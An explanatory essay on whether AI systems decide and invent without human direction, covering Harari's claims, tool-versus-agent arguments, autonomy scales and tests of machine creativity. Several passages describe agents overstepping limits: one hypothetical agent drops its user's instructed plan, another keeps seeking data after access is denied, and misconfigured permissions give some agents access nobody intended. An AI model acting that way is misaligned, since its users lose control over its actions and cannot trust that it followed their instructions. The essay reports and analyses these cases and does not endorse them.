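# AI systems that make decisions and produce new ideas without direct human direction

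## The claim that AI can decide and invent by itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a text, assessing a loan or proving a theorem. Some of these systems now make decisions that people used to make, and some produce ideas that nobody gave them. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, argues that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and create new ideas by itself, and that it can therefore take power away from people. He has repeated this argument since late 2022 in a book, in interviews and at conferences, though not always with the same wording or meaning.

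### From the printing press to the knife

Harari made an early version of the claim, limited to decisions, in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In a podcast conversation, Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*, he said that a stone knife and an atom bomb both strengthen people because people choose how to use them, whereas AI can make decisions by itself "and can therefore take power away from us". He also noted that it took a person to decide whether a printing press would print the Bible or Copernicus. His everyday example was an algorithm that collects data on a loan applicant and refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the bank can only answer that it believes its algorithm.

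In an April 2023 talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) emphasized the claim that AI can produce new ideas. He again compared AI with the printing press, this time arguing that a press cannot create a new book, while AI "can create completely new ideas". He also changed his comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that AI can produce more powerful AI, whereas a bomb cannot produce a more powerful bomb. He conceded that for its first few years AI would probably imitate the human work it had been fed. By September he was again emphasizing decisions. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and adding that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima.

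In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari put both claims in one sentence and no longer called AI a tool, as he had a year earlier. He wrote that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent". On deciding, he argued that knives and bombs do not choose whom to kill, whereas computers already decide who gets a mortgage or a job and who goes to prison. On inventing, he noted that gramophones played music but did not compose it, and that microscopes showed people their cells but did not synthesise drugs. He extended both claims in interviews around the book. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that AI would eventually decide which new AIs to develop. To Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, he described AI-made financial devices that no human could understand, let alone regulate.

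At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari compared AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He added that this knife can also invent "new kinds of knives", and that AI can create music, medicines and forms of money that did not exist before. In 2022 he had used the example of a knife to make nearly the opposite point, that no technology forces a particular use on anyone. People can use a knife for murder, surgery or salad, he said then.

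How much any of this tells us depends on what counts as AI, and Harari's definition is a problem. In The Singju Post's podcast transcript *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), he explains it with a coffee machine. He says a machine that makes coffee in a pre-programmed way is just an automatic machine. It becomes an AI when, after watching a customer for weeks, it predicts that they want an espresso and makes one before anybody presses a button. It is "really an AI" if it then offers a drink it has invented. If a machine must be able to decide and invent to count as AI, then "AI can decide and invent" is true by definition and does not show whether products sold as AI can do either. The definition also fits badly with some of his own evidence, since a loan algorithm chooses between answers that people supplied and does not seem to invent anything.

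### Three claims in one

Harari argues that AI makes decisions, that it invents, and that it can therefore take power from people. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

The loan algorithm decides without inventing, because its only possible outputs are yes and no, and a person specified both in advance. A program that proposes ten thousand molecules as possible drugs, including some that no chemist has ever drawn, may well have invented something. Chemists still decide which molecules to make, and none reaches a patient without a person's approval.

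A system can also make decisions and invent things by itself without gaining any power. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview with the journalist Jiménez Barca (2026), Harari's example of machine invention was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo chose its own moves and, in Harari's account, invented a new way to play, but nobody lost authority over anything outside the game.

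People can lose power even to a technology that neither decides nor invents. Harari himself reminded Edwards that within a few decades of the first steam engines and telegraphs, a handful of industrial countries had conquered or come to dominate the rest of the world. On a smaller scale, suppose a bank's managers adopt a printed points table, with points for income and deductions for missed payments, and forbid loan officers to depart from it. The managers have taken away the officers' discretion as thoroughly as if they had handed the decisions to an AI.

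Part of Harari's case survives the points-table example. With a printed table, power stays with the people who drew it up, and an angry applicant can find them and argue. When an algorithm works out its own rule from data, perhaps nobody chose the rule that led to the rejection. A machine that decides therefore does differ from a printed table, but the ability to decide does not imply the power to decide. People usually grant that power through delegation, which means giving a system the authority to settle a choice without prior approval.

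In his Davos talk, Harari noted that corporations, some rivers and some Hindu gods are already legal persons, able to own property or go to court, but that human executives or trustees have always made their decisions for them. An AI could make such decisions itself. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which is worth asking only if somebody can still refuse. AIs can also come to act as persons without formal approval, and Harari thought that the chance to refuse can pass. On social media, he said, bots have functioned as persons for at least a decade, and anyone who objected should have acted ten years ago.

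Whether it would be bad for humans to lose power is a separate question. In the speech that Taylor reported, Harari imagined an alien species that might be nice and might cure cancer, but would take control of the world from humans. He expected people to be terrified anyway. His ranking had become starker by October 2026, when the headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that fascism is not the worst case, because "Fascism is still human". Someone could agree that AI can decide and invent by itself and still reject that ranking.

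### Models, prompts and agents

Most of the systems in dispute today rest on a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. A training process adjusts these numbers against examples until the outputs improve. Programmers write the training process, but they do not write out the resulting behaviour rule by rule. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. The *prompt* is the text a person gives the model to work on. A bare model responds to its prompt and stops.

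Engineers use the word *agent* for an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reacting to the results. Harari uses the word more loosely, for any entity that makes decisions. His loan algorithm is an agent only in his sense, since it makes one decision and takes no further action.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something and receives a score, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so the system can find strategies its builders never thought of. AlphaGo learned partly in this way, by playing against itself. Its games were easy to score because the rules of Go determine who has won. The rules serve as a *verifier*, a procedure for telling good candidate ideas from bad ones. A proof checker does this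 for mathematical arguments, and a laboratory test does it for drugs. Harari expects AI to invent new financial devices and religions, among other things, but neither has a comparable verifier.

### Which choices the machine made

A machine can act "by itself" in a weak or a strong sense. A washing machine does so in the weak sense, because it runs unsupervised but a person decided beforehand everything it would do. Harari means the strong sense, in which the machine decides something that people left open. Otherwise his pre-programmed coffee machine would count. To check whether a given machine meets this standard, it helps to list the decisions involved.

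Inventive work involves five choices, whoever does it: which question to pursue, which approach to take, which candidate idea to put forward, whether that idea is good, and what to do with it. *Direction* is human instruction or approval that settles one of these choices. People and machines can divide the choices in very different ways, as three machines show.

| Choice | Pocket calculator | Satnav | Agent told only to "find something worth publishing" |
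|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The user types in the sum | The driver enters a destination | The agent picks a field and a problem |
| Approach | Engineers fixed the method | Engineers chose the method of searching the map | The agent picks a method, and can change it halfway |
| Candidate idea | None; the sum has one answer | The satnav proposes a route | The agent proposes a result |
| Judgement of it | Arithmetic settles it | The satnav ranks routes by a standard people chose, such as shortest time | The agent judges, on its own reading of "worth" |
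| Use of it | The user decides | The driver follows the route or ignores it | The agent submits the paper, if it has the means and the permission |

Capability is different from *autonomy*, which is how far a system acts without human involvement, though people often confuse the two. A very capable machine can have no autonomy. The calculator, for example, is better than any human at long division but makes none of the five choices.

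The satnav is harder to classify. It may propose a route that no one has ever driven, so in a weak sense it produces something new, and it picks that route from thousands without human supervision. But the driver chose the destination, engineers chose the criteria for ranking routes, and the driver can ignore the directions. If the same program runs unchanged in a driverless car, the choice of whether to follow the route passes to the machine.

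The agent's task is an *open-ended choice*, meaning that nobody has listed the options in advance and the standard of success is only partly stated. "Worth publishing" could mean true and surprising, or merely likely to get past an editor, and the agent has to choose an interpretation before it can judge its own work. Still, people had already decided that the output should be a publication, given the agent its tools and a budget, and trained its underlying model. Critics who hold that AI is still only a tool emphasize these earlier human choices.

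Real systems tend to fall between the satnav and the agent. Harari's best-documented example is the social media feed. In the account in The Singju Post, the companies set the question, which was how to make people spend more time on the platform, and the standard of judgement, since more time counted as success. The algorithms found the approach. Harari says they experimented on billions of users and discovered that hate, fear and greed hold attention best. They also picked each candidate, the next video or post, from material that people had made. Their picks went straight into use on users' screens. Harari holds that Facebook's algorithms helped to fuel the violent expulsion of Myanmar's Rohingya minority between 2016 and 2018. He says the company had only a handful of people trying to regulate what millions of users there saw, and none of them spoke Burmese.

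Those algorithms acted partly by themselves and partly on human instructions. No executive told them to promote hatred, but executives chose the goal and left the final choice to a machine with almost nobody checking it. Harari insists that the algorithms' role does not absolve the humans, who were responsible for those two decisions.

The division can also change from one hour to the next for a single system. A user could keep the same model and tools but prompt the publishing agent to prove a stated theorem by a stated method, run the proof through a checker and show the result to a mathematician before doing anything else. A person has then chosen the question and the approach, the checker tests whether the proof is correct, and the mathematician decides what to do with it. The agent still has to find the proof, which may be the hardest part of the work. The same breakdown applies to the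 proofs that AI systems have recently produced in mathematics. "By itself" would be a poor description of the theorem-proving job, though it was a fair one of the agent's first job, because the phrase describes how people set up the work at least as much as it describes the machine.

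## When a machine's choice counts as its own decision

Dividing inventive work into five choices shows which ones people left open and a machine settled. Some critics reply that a machine cannot decide anything, however its users set up the work. In their view, the loan algorithm and the publishing agent are tools, and every decision belongs to some person. If they are right, Harari's claim fails because it assumes that a machine can decide.

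### The argument that AI is a tool

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, takes this position in direct reply to Harari. Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, calls his way of thinking "erroneous but increasingly dominant". Her argument has three premises, though she leaves the last one unstated:

1. Agency requires four things: intentionality, forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity.
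2. Machines are not currently capable of these.
3. Only an agent can make a decision.

It follows that people make all the decisions and that AI is an advanced tool in their hands.

The four features match those in psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of human agency. In *Agency*, Bandura writes that people form intentions that include plans for carrying them out (intentionality), and that they set goals and foresee the likely results of their actions (forethought). They also regulate their own conduct (self-reactiveness) and examine how they are functioning (self-reflectiveness, which Margaryan calls self-reflexivity).

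Bandura's definition of agency describes people and opens with "the human capability" to influence events. Using it to test whether machines have agency creates a problem like the one in Harari's coffee machine example, where the conclusion depended largely on how AI was defined. A definition drawn from human psychology will tend to exclude machines whatever they do. Margaryan partly avoids this by writing that machines "currently" lack the features, which is a claim about today's machines that evidence could overturn.

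The relevant evidence depends on how one reads the features. If they are kinds of behaviour, an AI agent that writes a plan, estimates what each step will achieve and corrects itself after a failed step shows at least some of them. If they are conscious experiences, the premise may well be true of every existing machine. But a program with no experiences can still turn down a mortgage applicant under a rule that no person chose, so the premise, read this way, does not establish who or what picked the outcome.

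Margaryan, following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, answers that the agency people attribute to machines really passes to those who design and control them. This is a fair description of the managers who chose to use a loan algorithm, but a poor one of an individual rejection that no manager or programmer considered.

The tool view includes advice about how to use AI, which Margaryan thinks should remain firmly under human control. She discusses a 1960 paper by the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers did the routine work. She treats the paper as a forerunner of talk about human–machine "collaboration", a term she rejects because collaborators need similar status. Still, Licklider's division of labour is close to the one the tool view recommends. Of the five choices,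 people keep the question, the candidate idea and the judgement of that idea. A system that formulates hypotheses is doing work Licklider reserved for people, whether or not anyone calls it a tool.

Wood and Rebera (2026) go further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper mainly about military AI. In a footnote, they deny that machines decide, choose or act at all, and say that machines "execute processes" in line with their programming or construction. Yet they also explain that a machine-learning system determines part of its own program during training, and that people may not know which parts came from them and which from the data. Being in line with its programming is therefore a weak constraint on such a system. They also refer to "decision-makers" that may not be human, which may be only a slip but suggests that the verb "decide"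 is hard to avoid.

A human brain also runs processes in line with its construction, so that description alone does not distinguish people from machines. Wood and Rebera argue that people differ because they can judge a situation without applying a rule, and that nobody can reduce this ability to code. If anybody could, they argue, somebody probably would have done it already.

Trained systems regularly acquire skills that no programmer wrote down as rules, so they may have this kind of judgement too, and only tests of their behaviour can show whether they do.

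### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to talk about a machine's choices without first settling what goes on inside it, which he called the *intentional stance*. It differs from predicting an object's behavior from its physics, or from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes the method. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly.

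Dennett's test is practical, as Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains. An object passes if treating it as though it had beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour successfully, and more efficiently than the alternatives. Good chess computers pass the test, which does not require an object to "really" have beliefs or desires.

Dennett allowed that one can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, which can make the test look too easy. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that, at noon, wanted a temperature of 65 degrees, perceived that the room was colder, and closed its switch in the belief that this would warm the room. Bennett therefore looks for what he calls unity, as when an animal seeks food in many different ways, each in response to different sights or smells. A physiologist would find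 nothing common to all these episodes that was absent from the animal's other behaviour. The episodes share the goal of food, so talk of goals allows predictions that a mechanical description does not. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

Engineers also define agents by what they do, but disagree about how much an agent has to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, cite the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that includes thermostats. AI companies require more of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which requires a language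 model to direct its own processes and use of tools. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares industry definitions and finds that autonomy is the only feature they agree on.

None of these definitions requires consciousness. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that artificial agents cannot form true intentions, and use "intention" broadly for whatever prompts an action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents with access to email and files, cites Dennett and uses words such as "believed" and "refused" only for observable behaviour and the agents' own reports. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, and objects that legal definitions attribute deliberation to what is really the probabilistic prediction of text. This is a good warning to regulators who assume that a system reasons as people do,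 but it is less of an objection to Dennett, because knowing that a chess program only does arithmetic does not help anyone predict its next move.

On the functional view, a machine's choice counts as its own decision when people left several options open, the machine selected one, and its goal predicts that selection better than any rule people gave it.

### Four machines

A thermostat makes no decisions on either view, because it has none of Margaryan's four features and its owner chose the temperature. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the thermostat as an example of a machine that responds to changing conditions by following a fixed rule.

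A chess program is a harder case. It examines the replies its opponent could make to each move, which is a limited kind of forethought, but it does not evaluate whether to play at all. On the functional view, it decides only its moves. Its opponent would need far too long to work through the program's calculations by hand, but can safely predict that the program will take an undefended queen.

Wood and Rebera describe two uses of an opaque recognition system, one whose route from input to output nobody can trace. In the first, security staff use the system to flag possible threats. It flags an unarmed person, but an operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. In the second, engineers put the same system into a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The same mistake can then become an attack, perhaps out of communication range, where nobody can halt it.

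Someone who thinks the weapon decided to attack and someone who thinks it executed a process can expect the same behaviour from it. Both can see that the danger comes from removing the operator's choice. To that extent they are arguing about words, and we can't tell from either description who should answer for the death. But Wood and Rebera also predict that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers and miss a reason to hold fire, for example that the soldiers are bathing. Trials could confirm or refute that prediction, whether or not we say the system decides.

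The last machine is the most autonomous agent that Feng and colleagues describe. It writes a report on the economics of AI and changes its plan as it finds new material or meets obstacles. Suppose its user had told it to follow a plan of summarising published studies. The agent finds that the best studies are behind a paywall, so it downloads government data and analyses that instead. It has planned, acted and corrected itself, at least in the behavioural sense. It also meets Bennett's condition, because reading articles, downloading data and writing code have little in common except the report they serve. And it has set aside an instruction because it rated another plan more highly.

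The choice of words can affect what people expect. The heating stays off if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, but this agent will probably look for another database if it is denied one, since Feng and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as trying again until they solve a problem or find a way to avoid it. A user who thinks of the agent as a tool may expect it to stop. Someone can call it a tool without expecting that, but then calling it a tool gives no reassurance that people can control it.

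Calling a system an agent can also mislead people into expecting it to know its limits, as a competent estate agent would. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. In behavioural terms, that is a failure of self-reflexivity, and Margaryan was right about them on this point. The four features seem more useful as separate tests than as a single condition for agency, because a system can plan well but examine itself badly.

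### How much a person directs

If a machine's decision depends on what people left open, human direction is a matter of degree. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role. They describe five ways a single agent, with the same model and tools, could handle the same request. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

A user acting as an *operator* plans everything, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions, such as search terms. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A *consultant* cannot take over, but can pause the agent, give it feedback and ask it to redo a step. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission, such as to log in to a website. An *observer* can only read the activity log and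 press an emergency off switch.

Set against the five choices, the example divides roughly as follows.

| Choice | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, within the original request | User | User keeps the hypotheses | Agent drafts research questions, user reviews them | Agent | Agent |
| Approach | User plans | User edits the agent's plan | Agent plans, user asks for changes | Agent plans and shows the plan | Agent plans and replans |
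| Candidate findings | User, with the agent's help | Both | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Judgement of them | User | User, with access to all the work | Agent, with the user's comments | Agent; user confirms the format | Agent |
| Use of the report | User | User | User | User | User |

The last row never changes, because the example always ends with a report for the user. The scale measures involvement in the task but not how far the effects of the results extend, so an agent that went on to publish its report, or to trade shares based on it, could be at the same level as one that only delivered it.

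An approver can also end up approving things that hardly matter. In the example, the user supplies passwords and confirms that the report will be a casual document with bullet points, while the agent chooses the research questions and datasets, which largely determine the report's conclusions. Feng and colleagues recognise a related problem, that users may lose interest and approve whatever appears on the screen.

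Their definition of a user as whoever issues the initial request raises another difficulty, because that can be another AI. An agent can therefore ask its user for approval even if no person has decided anything since the work began. User involvement usually means human direction when a person sits at the keyboard, but a large team of agents can have user involvement without any human direction.

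To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues would first run it on a task with no help. If it missed a set standard of success, they would add user involvement each round until it passed. The resulting levels could support certificates that limit how autonomously an agent may operate. But this test partly measures skill, so the weaker of two agents would need more help and get a lower level even if their developers designed both to work alone.

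Morris and colleagues set out an older scale in *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people), published in 2023. It has six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. "Tool" here describes a way of using a system, so the same language model can be a tool for someone checking grammar and a collaborator for someone drafting a novel. This partly eases the dispute over what AI is.

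This scale also blurs the five choices. At the expert level, the AI drives the interaction while people guide it or do parts of the task. The scale's example is scientific discovery, such as protein folding. AlphaFold, the best-known program in that field, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence very well, but a researcher chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction. AlphaFold produces the candidate but doesn't seem to drive the rest of the interaction.

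The scales differ even at their top levels. Feng and colleagues' level-five agent has no means of consulting its user. In *Levels of AGI*, a level-five agent works without continuous oversight but knows when to consult people. On the scale Mirsky proposes in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a level-four system has full autonomy that a human can override, and a level-five system has full autonomy in all conditions. To reach level three on Mirsky's scale, an agent must recognise the limits of its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* places its agents at level two because they lacked that ability, although they acted on real files and sent real emails.

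Official definitions are vaguer. The most influential come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 other documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and traced most regulatory definitions of an AI system to the OECD's work. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that pursue goals "with a degree of autonomy", sense and affect their surroundings, and use tools when needed. It reserves "agentic AI" for groups of coordinated agents that work on complex objectives with minimal human supervision.

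The phrase "a degree of autonomy" could describe an agent that picks its own research question or one that picks only the order of its web searches. Jego likewise criticises official definitions for treating autonomy as a single quantity. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) comes closer to separating these choices because it considers hypotheses, experiments and reasoning individually. However, it grades systems by their proficiency in each, so a skilled system under close supervision could score as highly as an unsupervised one.

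Separating the five choices also helps with a disagreement about control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people cede. *Levels of AGI* cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for the opposite view, that high automation and high human control can coexist. Both can be right when a person and a system divide the choices between them. A chemist who lets a system choose the method gives up control of that choice, but can still fully control which disease to study and which drug to test. This division is no longer possible when the system makes all five choices.

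### Autonomy, capability and authority

People confuse autonomy with both capability and authority. Authority is what a system is permitted to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting agents, counts access to data and systems as authority, along with the power to make binding commitments where an organisation grants it. It finds that organisations are getting better at describing what an agent can do, but often have no consistent method for deciding what it may do.

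A system can be high on any one of the three and low on the others. AlphaFold is highly capable: *Levels of AGI* rates it above the world's top scientists at its single task. But it runs only when someone enters a sequence, and it has no power over what happens next. Feng and colleagues imagine a highly autonomous agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background and does large volumes of sums without supervision, but it cannot open a web page.

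A program can have high authority even if it can do very little and runs only when someone starts it. Suppose a bank turns its printed points table for loan applications into a small program. A clerk enters each application by hand, the program adds up the points, and the managers forbid anyone to overturn the result. A regulator who looked only for advanced or highly autonomous AI would miss this program.

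In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner as having low authority and medium autonomy. It works in a fairly simple environment, whereas an AI personal assistant may read sensitive data and act for its user across several systems. Larsen concludes that the assistant needs much more scrutiny.

Definitions of autonomy differ. Feng and colleagues define it by how far a system is meant to run without its user. The World Economic Forum also considers how far the system decides how to pursue an objective and sets its own sub-goals. A washing machine is autonomous only in the first sense, while Harari's claim requires autonomy in both senses.

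Larsen treats autonomy and authority as choices made by the people who deploy a system. *Levels of AGI* also treats autonomy as a choice, and gives the example of driving examiners, who will have reason to use cars that do not drive themselves even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. Capability still matters, because a system that loses track of its task after ten minutes cannot usefully work alone for a day. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may grant broad permissions to a system that performs poorly on long tasks, so the freedom a system has does not show how reliably it will use that freedom.

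An agent can also gain authority by accident. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) warns that misconfigured permissions may give agents broader access than anyone intended. An agent can then make a choice that nobody delegated to it, without bypassing any security controls.

### What a goal leaves open

Someone who accepts all these distinctions might still defend the tool view by arguing that a person gave the agent its goal, so whatever the agent did to pursue that goal, it did on that person's instructions.

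But the same argument would apply to people. An editor who commissions an article about housing has given a reporter a goal, and nobody would conclude that the editor chose the interviewees. Margaryan could reply that the reporter has agency and the program does not. That may be so, but how much the editor decided depends on what the editor asked for, not on whether a reporter or a program received the instruction.

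Some goals determine what an agent must do to meet them. A request to add two numbers has one correct answer, and a request for the shortest route usually does too, even if the driver doesn't know the route in advance. An instruction to win at chess, by contrast, allows many reasonable moves. A request for help in understanding the economic impact of AI leaves open whether to look at wages, jobs or productivity, which data to use and whose estimates to trust. Two agents could follow that request faithfully and reach opposite conclusions, one finding a benefit and the other a loss. The request would explain why each agent wrote a report, but not why their conclusions differed.

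The World Economic Forum uses much the same distinction to advise organisations on when they need an agent. Its key test is whether they can define success without specifying every step. If they can fix every step in advance, they have automation, however complicated the workflow. An organisation that follows this advice adopts an agent because it wants to leave some choices to the agent.

A machine's designers can cause its choices without making them. A critic could object that the designers settled those choices when they built the machine, since its code and training led to everything it did. But the programmers of a strong chess engine caused its moves, and many of those programmers could not have found or explained them. With a trained model, the causes also include a mass of data that no one has read in full. Parents and teachers help cause a reporter's choices too, but the reporter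 still makes them.

People can bring a machine's choice back under their direction by approving it, provided they know what they are approving and can refuse. The approver who confirmed the bullet points directed the report's format but not the choice of dataset, which the agent made without asking. The user who assigned a plan directed the work only until the agent stopped following it, and may never learn when that happened unless they check the log.

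## What makes an idea new, and whose idea it is

A machine can make a decision that people left open without producing a new idea. When the agent gave up on paywalled studies and analysed government data instead, it made its own decision, but any economist could have suggested the same approach. Harari also claims that AI creates new ideas, which people doubted machines could do even before the electronic computer existed.

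In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning readers against exaggerated hopes, but she thought the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if it were given a suitable notation for harmony. She also saw that people could run made-up formulas through the engine and get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of calculating. So she accepted that the engine could produce something new, but denied that the novelty would be the engine's own.

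### Turing's two replies

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered two versions of Ada Lovelace's remark in the paper that introduced the Turing test. One version is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or follow from well-known general principles.

Anyone who dismisses a machine's idea because it came from training would have to dismiss nearly everything in the history of science, because scientists also learn from earlier work. This is a good reply to critics who apply a double standard. But it would hold even if neither people nor machines had ever originated anything, and it doesn't explain how to tell an original idea from a copied one.

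The other version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he predicted hastily what they would do and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who has learned the rules of chess does not know every good game. A machine that works out the consequences of its instructions may therefore arrive at something its programmers did not know.

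That much seems right, but a machine can surprise people without having an idea. Lovelace's published instructions for calculating a series of numbers swap two variables in one division. The engine would have surprised her with a wrong answer, but nobody would have said it had had an idea. Turing mentions a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Its replies were unpredictable for all practical purposes, but they contained no ideas.

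Turing's more useful suggestion was that Lovelace had lacked evidence. The Analytical Engine was in principle a universal computer, so a big and fast enough version could imitate any other digital machine, including one that learns, but she had no learning machine to look at. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and keeps growing if it is above that size. Turing thought most minds answer an idea with less than one idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do that too, and admitted that the comparison proved nothing.

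### Output that the makers cannot explain

Surprise might count for more if the person surprised knew everything about the machine. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), built a test on this thought. A program passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
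3. The program's designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced the output from its architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The last condition excludes surprises that resulted from Turing's own haste. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no program could meet this condition, because anyone able to build a program could, with enough time, work out how it reached its output. Even if the program learned, its designer could deduce what data it must have learned from.

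The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* objects that the condition doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17. If a rough explanation is enough, such as that the program took an input, processed it and gave an answer, then no program could pass, and neither could any person, since the same explanation applies to people.

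Large language models make this problem worse. If someone asks one for the capital of France, its makers cannot trace exactly how its billions of numbers produced "Paris". If an explanation must be that detailed, "Paris" passes the test. Bringsjord could reply that the model read the answer many times in training, and that this is explanation enough. But then "it trained on a great deal of mathematics" starts to look like an adequate explanation of a new proof. The test also makes originality depend on the makers' ignorance. If researchers learned to trace fully how a model produced a proof, the proof would stop being original even though it had not changed.

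Bringsjord has since applied the argument to deep learning, the method behind today's models. In a conversation published by Mind Matters (2020), he said that the engineering that prepares a system to learn is "highly premeditated" and "precludes creativity". Engineers do plan the data, the scoring and the design of the network, but this doesn't determine what the system will produce, just as planning a school timetable doesn't determine what a pupil will write in an essay.

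Riedl proposed a replacement that drops the requirement of mystery. A human evaluator picks a type of work and sets constraints on it. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each time the program succeeds, the evaluator adds another constraint, until the program fails. Systems can then be compared by the average number of rounds they last across many evaluators.

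According to Riedl, no story generator could pass his test in 2014, but any current chatbot will write the talking-cat story in seconds. The program probably didn't copy the story, because the mixture of demands is so odd. Passing is still weak evidence of invention, since the evaluator supplied the plot and Riedl requires only a story as good as one an unskilled amateur could write.

A definition of origination need not depend on whether anyone is baffled by the result. A system *originates* a decision or idea if no person specified it and the system did not copy it from a single source. The answer "Paris" does not qualify, because thousands of texts each contain the whole answer. Turing's sixteen-figure numbers do qualify, if they count as ideas, so an idea can be original in this sense and still be worthless.

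### New to whom, and how new

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. She distinguishes two senses of "novel". A *P-creative* idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, even if many others have had it before. An idea is also *H-creative* (H for historical) if no one in history has had it before.

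Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* illustrates P-creativity with a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She is still creative even though Shakespeare wrote the line first. Her creativity is open to dispute if an adult had been talking around the subject with her and had mentioned one or two elements of the comparison.

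Boden's clearest machine example of H-creativity is a three-dimensional silicon chip that an AI program designed in the early 1980s. The chip earned a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person. Shakespeare's line is a less certain example, since he borrowed many of his plots and might have borrowed the image too. Someone may always find an earlier case that disproves a claim of historical novelty.

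It is harder to show that an idea was new to a language model than to the girl, because the model was almost certainly trained on *Macbeth* and many essays about it. Researchers can search the training data for the model's exact words, but that search would miss paraphrases. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore counts an output as novel only if nothing in the training data has the same meaning. This standard is better but awkward to apply, because the search tools are biased towards short documents and text near the start of a document. Two outputs with the same score may therefore differ in how new they are. Even a perfect search would show only that the idea was new to the model, since someone might have published it after the training data ended.

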